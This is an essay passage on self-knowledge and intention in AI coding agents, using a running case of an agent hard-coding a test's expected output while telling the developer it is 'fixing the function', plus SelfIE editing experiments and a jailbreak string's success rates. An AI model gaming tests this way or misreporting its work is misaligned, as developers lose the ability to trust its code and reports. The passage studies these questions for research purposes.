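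In *The Mud of Experience and Kinds of Awareness*, Josep Corbí (2007) argues that Moran ties deliberation too closely to effort of will. On that picture, people either force themselves to keep their resolutions or observe their passions from outside. Corbí describes a third possibility, which he calls receptive passivity. A person following a mathematical proof doesn't choose the conclusion, but isn't a mere spectator either. Another example is the drawing that people can see as an old woman or a young one. Straining to see the old woman doesn't work, but a friend can help by saying, "Look at that as a large nose." Corbí thinks people can attend to their own emotions in this receptive way. The patient could then come to terms with her feeling without studying herself as a stranger would.

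Moran replies that making a decision usually takes no effort. If he concludes that he doesn't want to tell a friend what a reader said about the friend's manuscript, that conclusion already is his desire, and he needn't do anything further to produce it. He welcomes the idea of receptive passivity but distinguishes it from taking a pill and waiting for it to work. People who try to change an attitude this way must observe the results before they can speak for the attitude with authority.

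Moran and Corbí disagree less than they first seem to, and Corbí's drawing suggests a further use for readings. The friend's remark about the nose helps the viewer see an old woman, rather than serving as evidence from which she infers that she is seeing one. Likewise, the agent could use a reading to look again at the line it is about to write, rather than as evidence about its state.

### Reporting the reading and carrying on

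Suppose the agent receives the reading just before it writes "21". It tells the developer, "I am hard-coding the expected output", and then continues exactly as it would have without the reading. We can call this version the *reporting agent*.

The reporting agent's message is true, and it is more useful to the developer than "I am fixing the function". Moran accepts that a self-attribution can be better confirmed than an avowal and can predict behaviour better. But the agent has only a self-attribution. If the tool had mistakenly returned "write a general solution", the agent would have reported that and still written the line that returns 21, so the mistake would have been in the report. If the developer asked why it was hard-coding the answer, the agent, like the colleague, could only consult the tool again or guess.

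Carrying on doesn't by itself show that an agent lacks practical knowledge. A woman opening a window doesn't stop when a friend remarks that she is opening it, because she already knew. The reporting agent is different because the reading doesn't affect any of its decisions, so it would have carried on whatever the reading showed.

### Reconsidering in the light of the reading

A *reconsidering agent* receives the same words and considers whether to do what they describe. The developer wanted a function that counts working days, but a line that always returns 21 doesn't count them. The agent might therefore stop and write a general solution. It might instead continue with the line, either because its only goal is to pass the test or because it is using the line as a temporary stand-in while it checks the test script.

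If the model stops, it gains no practical knowledge of hard-coding, because it isn't hard-coding. It writes a general solution instead, and it can have practical knowledge of doing that. If it continues, "I am hard-coding the expected output" can express its decision. It can say why it is hard-coding, and if it types "12" by accident, it will correct the code rather than its description.

One objection is that the decision supplies this knowledge and the reading only prompts the decision. A question from the developer, such as "Are you about to hard-code this?", could have had the same effect, and so could a false reading. Suppose the agent had been writing an honest repair when the tool wrongly returned "hard-code the expected output". The agent might then have considered hard-coding for the first time, liked the idea and done it. It would know what it was doing just as well as if the reading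 had been true. So the truth of the reading can't be what makes the later knowledge practical.

The reply is that an agent can choose an action only under a description it has. Before the reading, it may have thought of its action only as making the test pass. The reading gives it another description under which it can choose or reject the action. Anscombe's knowledge condition applies in the same way to a visitor who leans on a doorbell without knowing it. Once someone tells him he is ringing the bell, he can step away or keep leaning to annoy the household. If he keeps leaning, his own choice makes the ringing intentional, even though he learned the description from someone else.

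Both sides are partly right. The reading can be indispensable, because the agent might not have thought of that description without it. It supplies the content of the decision and some relevant information, but it doesn't make the resulting knowledge practical. The same words first describe a state and then express what the agent has decided to do, so it is slightly misleading to say that the reading itself becomes practical knowledge.

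The colleague can't use the reading this way. Both can learn from it that the agent is about to hard-code the output, but only the agent can settle whether to do so by answering "Shall I do this?" The colleague could stop the run, but that would be a decision about what to do to the agent. The agent would have this advantage even if its explainer and readings were no better than the colleague's.

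The agent has the advantage only if its decision affects the code. It might write "On reflection, I will go on" when the state behind the hard-coding would have produced the hard-coded line whatever the agent wrote. The decision would then have no effect, like the thoughts of Wittgenstein's leaves. Experimenters could test this by giving the agent a good reason to stop and seeing whether it does. If it announces that it will stop and then returns 21, it is in the gambler's position.

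A model can also undermine its decision by asking the tool what it has decided. Moran describes someone who tosses a coin to settle whether to take a job, then wants to toss it again to make sure. If he is committed to the first result, the second toss is pointless, and if the first toss didn't commit him, the second can't either. An agent that treats its own decision as one more state to look up hasn't yet made up its mind. Like the man at the pump with his display, a model can still sensibly use readings to check whether it is carrying out a decision, especially if it has often failed to do so before.

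### Why the past is out of reach

If the reading arrives after the agent has written the line, any decision the agent then makes about hard-coding the output can't have guided the writing of that line. About that line, the agent can only ask whether it was hard-coding the output, which is a theoretical question.

Approving of the line afterwards doesn't change this. Suppose the visitor learns that he has been ringing the bell for ten seconds and says, "Good, I would have done it anyway." He may be right, but he wasn't ringing it intentionally during those ten seconds. He can apologise, or accept responsibility for disturbing the household, without having known at the time what he was doing.

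However, the agent can usually still decide whether to delete the line or leave it in place. Leaving it is a new choice, which the agent can make knowing that the line is hard-coded. It can also decide what to tell the developer. If it has the reading when it writes "I am fixing the function", it may be deceiving the developer intentionally, even if it wrote the code without any such understanding.

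Many actions also take longer than a single line. If the agent is hard-coding answers to fifty tests and receives a reading after the tenth, it can still decide what to do about the other forty. It might then correctly say that it is hard-coding the answers, and that knowledge could guide the rest of its work. It would still know about the first ten only by observation, unless it had understood what it was doing at the time. So using the tool earlier matters more than using it more often.

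### Reports that make themselves true

A developer might try to guarantee that the agent's code matches its words by training it to do whatever it reports that it is doing. If this *self-fulfilling agent* writes "I am hard-coding the output", it hard-codes the output.

David Velleman's theory of intention seems to fit this case well. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* explains, for him an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, that the person has because they want it to come true, and that represents itself as an expectation of this kind. Without the desire, a self-fulfilling expectation isn't an intention. An insomniac may lie awake because he expects to, but he doesn't intend to.

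Richard Holton, in *Free Will XV*, explains a consequence that Velleman calls epistemic freedom. Suppose a woman will have tea if she concludes she will have tea, and coffee if she concludes she will have coffee. She can correctly conclude either, although the two conclusions are incompatible. The self-fulfilling agent is in the same position. Before it reports, it can write either "I am hard-coding" or "I am writing a general solution", and whichever it writes will come true.

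Both reports would be accurate, so this freedom gives the agent no reason to prefer one. It needs a reason to do one thing rather than the other, so it must return to Moran's question, "Shall I do this?" If it can't ask that question, it may be more like the insomniac than like someone with an intention. Training gives it a disposition to match words and code, but that isn't obviously a desire to make the words true.

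Adding the activation tool makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent is writing an honest repair, and the tool wrongly returns "hard-code the expected output". The reporting agent would make a false report. The self-fulfilling agent would repeat the reading in its report and then hard-code the output, which would make the reading true. Anyone who could edit the readings could therefore also control the code that the self-fulfilling agent writes.

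Acting on someone else's words can still be intentional. Anscombe's shopper may be following a list his wife wrote, but he understands it as instructions for what to buy, and he could refuse to go. An agent that treats every description of itself as an order cannot reject one as false or as a bad idea. The more promising design would combine the other agent's ability to reconsider with this agent's reliability, so that reasons determine the report and the code then follows it.

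### Changing the model from outside

SelfIE's editing methods also make a model fit a description, but by a different route. In the method that Chen and colleagues call Supervised Control, the researchers choose an activation $v$ that SelfIE reads in the way they want. They then adjust the weights $\theta$ of a single layer $\ell$ to bring its output at position $i$ closer to $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \left(v - f_\theta^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1})_i\right)^2$$

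Here $f_\theta^{\ell}$ is the layer's computation and $h^{\ell-1}$ is its input. In one test, the researchers instructed LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to treat humans as more important than aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then edited layer 6 towards an activation that SelfIE read as being about equality, which took two updates and 20 seconds. The edited model gave the two species equal weight in 96 scenarios and put humans first in 2. When they used randomly chosen activations for the edit instead, the model still put humans first in 95.

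Their other method, Reinforcement Control, doesn't need a chosen activation. An evaluator reads the SelfIE description $z$ of the layer's output $\tilde{h}$ and gives it a reward of +1 or −1. The method then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{reward}(z) \cdot \frac{\tilde{h}^{\top}\, \text{sg}(\tilde{h})}{\lVert \text{sg}(\tilde{h}) \rVert^2}$$

where $\text{sg}$ tells the program to treat the activation as a constant when it calculates the update. A positive reward strengthens the layer's output along its present direction, and a negative reward weakens it. The researchers applied eight updates to layer 15, using a question about making a petrol bomb and penalising readings that mentioned harmful objects. They then tried an attack string that had previously drawn harmful answers to 89.06 per cent of 388 other requests. It now succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time, and the model still answered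 95.85 per cent of a set of factual questions that it had answered correctly before.

Ordinary explainer training changes the explainer when the words and the activation don't match. Here, training changes the model whose activation is read, much as a shopper changes what is in his basket to fit his list. But the researchers choose the words the activation must match, and an optimisation program makes the changes. Even when LLaMA itself acted as the evaluator, it judged only whether a text contained harmful objects and didn't decide that its own activations should change.

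An agent with access to its own weights could perhaps run such a program on itself. It might then have practical knowledge that it was editing itself. But it would have to wait to find out whether the edit had worked, like Moran's person who takes a pill. It couldn't yet avow the attitude it was trying to acquire.

### Evidence that a report governs an action

A report can match an action almost perfectly without influencing it. Let $R$ be the report and $A$ the action. A report predicts well if

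$$P(A = r \mid R = r)$$

is high. It governs the action if

$$P(A = r \mid do(R = r))$$

is also high for each report $r$ that the agent could have given. As in the earlier intervention test, $do$ means that experimenters set the report themselves.

Suppose an agent reports its approach before each of 200 tasks, and the report matches its code 190 times. The reports might only predict the code, or they might control it. To find out which, the experimenters replace each report with its opposite before the agent writes any code. If the code matches the replacement about 10 times, the original reports were only good predictions. If it matches about 190 times, the words in that position control the code. These figures are invented, and real results would probably fall somewhere in between.

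Further checks would be needed even after a clear result, because almost any text can influence what a language model writes next.

| What the experimenters do | Result if the agent's report governs its action as a decision would |
|---|---|
| Insert the same words as a description of a different agent's work | The code doesn't follow them |
| Give the agent a good reason to change its approach | The report and the code both change |
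| Give it that reason but hold the old report fixed | The code changes less, or the agent objects to the report |
| Insert a line of code that conflicts with the report | The agent corrects the line without being asked |

If an agent's code changes in the check that holds its report fixed, the written sentence wasn't controlling the code. The agent might still have practical knowledge, provided that the understanding the sentence would normally express was in control. A woman who says "I'm opening the window" doesn't open it by saying so. Her understanding of what she is doing guides her, and the words express it. The self-fulfilling agent is a special case in which the sentence itself is in control.

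The 2025 and 2026 experiments already discussed provide only part of this evidence. Guo and colleagues patched activations but never replaced an explanation to see whether the answer would change to match. In G. and Lindsey's prefill experiment, the model reported on an answer it had already finished, so the report couldn't guide the answer. Lindsey's instruction to think about aquariums influenced Claude's activations, but the instruction came from him, and Claude wasn't reporting on itself.

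Hao and Ho's work on what "I" refers to comes closer in one respect, because it shows that self-descriptions can affect choices. But the researchers selected the descriptions and trained them into the models. The models made choices about described scenarios and didn't report a present action and then carry it out. None of these experiments shows an agent receiving a reading, reconsidering its action for reasons, and then acting on a report that expresses the result.

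### Answering for what one says

An agent that passed these tests might still lack something people expect of one another, the ability to take a stand and answer for it. In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse (2026) argues that reflective self-consciousness is this ability, and that merely observing one's own states isn't enough. Rousse separates the ability from having experiences, and mentions speculation that a system might have it without being conscious. We can therefore ask whether the coding agent has this ability without settling whether it feels anything.

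Rousse analyses answerability for beliefs into six capacities. A subject must be able to

1. guide itself by the norms of a practice
2. commit itself to claims about its situation
3. keep those commitments over time
4. notice when they conflict with each other or with new evidence
5. revise them when they turn out to be mistaken, and be motivated to do so
6. explain all this to others when they ask.

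Rousse extends the idea to action through desires and intentions that respond to what a person thinks is worth doing. People who can't influence their motives in this way can only predict what they will do, as in "I'm going to lose my temper". The reporting agent's statement "I am hard-coding the output" is of the same kind. But if the reconsidering agent writes it after deciding to go on, the developer can ask it to justify or abandon what it is doing.

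According to Rousse, current language models don't meet this standard. They often accept a user's correction even when their original answer was right and the user gave no evidence. A model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" may only be adjusting its text to fit the conversation. Rousse calls this causal updating and contrasts it with normative revision, in which a subject withdraws a claim because something has shown it to be false.

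Rousse argues for this verdict on current models without running an experiment, and it depends on behaviour that probably varies between models. Part of it is easy to test. After the agent decides to write a general solution, the developer could say in one run that returning 21 would be better, without giving a reason, and in another explain that the function is meant to be a temporary stand-in. An agent that answered for its decision should keep the general solution more often after the bare assertion than after the explanation. This pattern would count against the view that the agent only goes along with whatever the user wrote last. It wouldn't prove that the agent revises its plans because it recognises reasons, since training could produce the pattern in other ways.

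Keeping commitments over time is harder for the agent. Rousse points out that what a model learns in one conversation normally doesn't carry over to the next. The agent could save a note saying "I will replace the stand-in with a real function", find it in a later session, adopt the promise as its own and carry it out. But at first it would know what it had promised only from the note, and it would have to decide again whether to do it.
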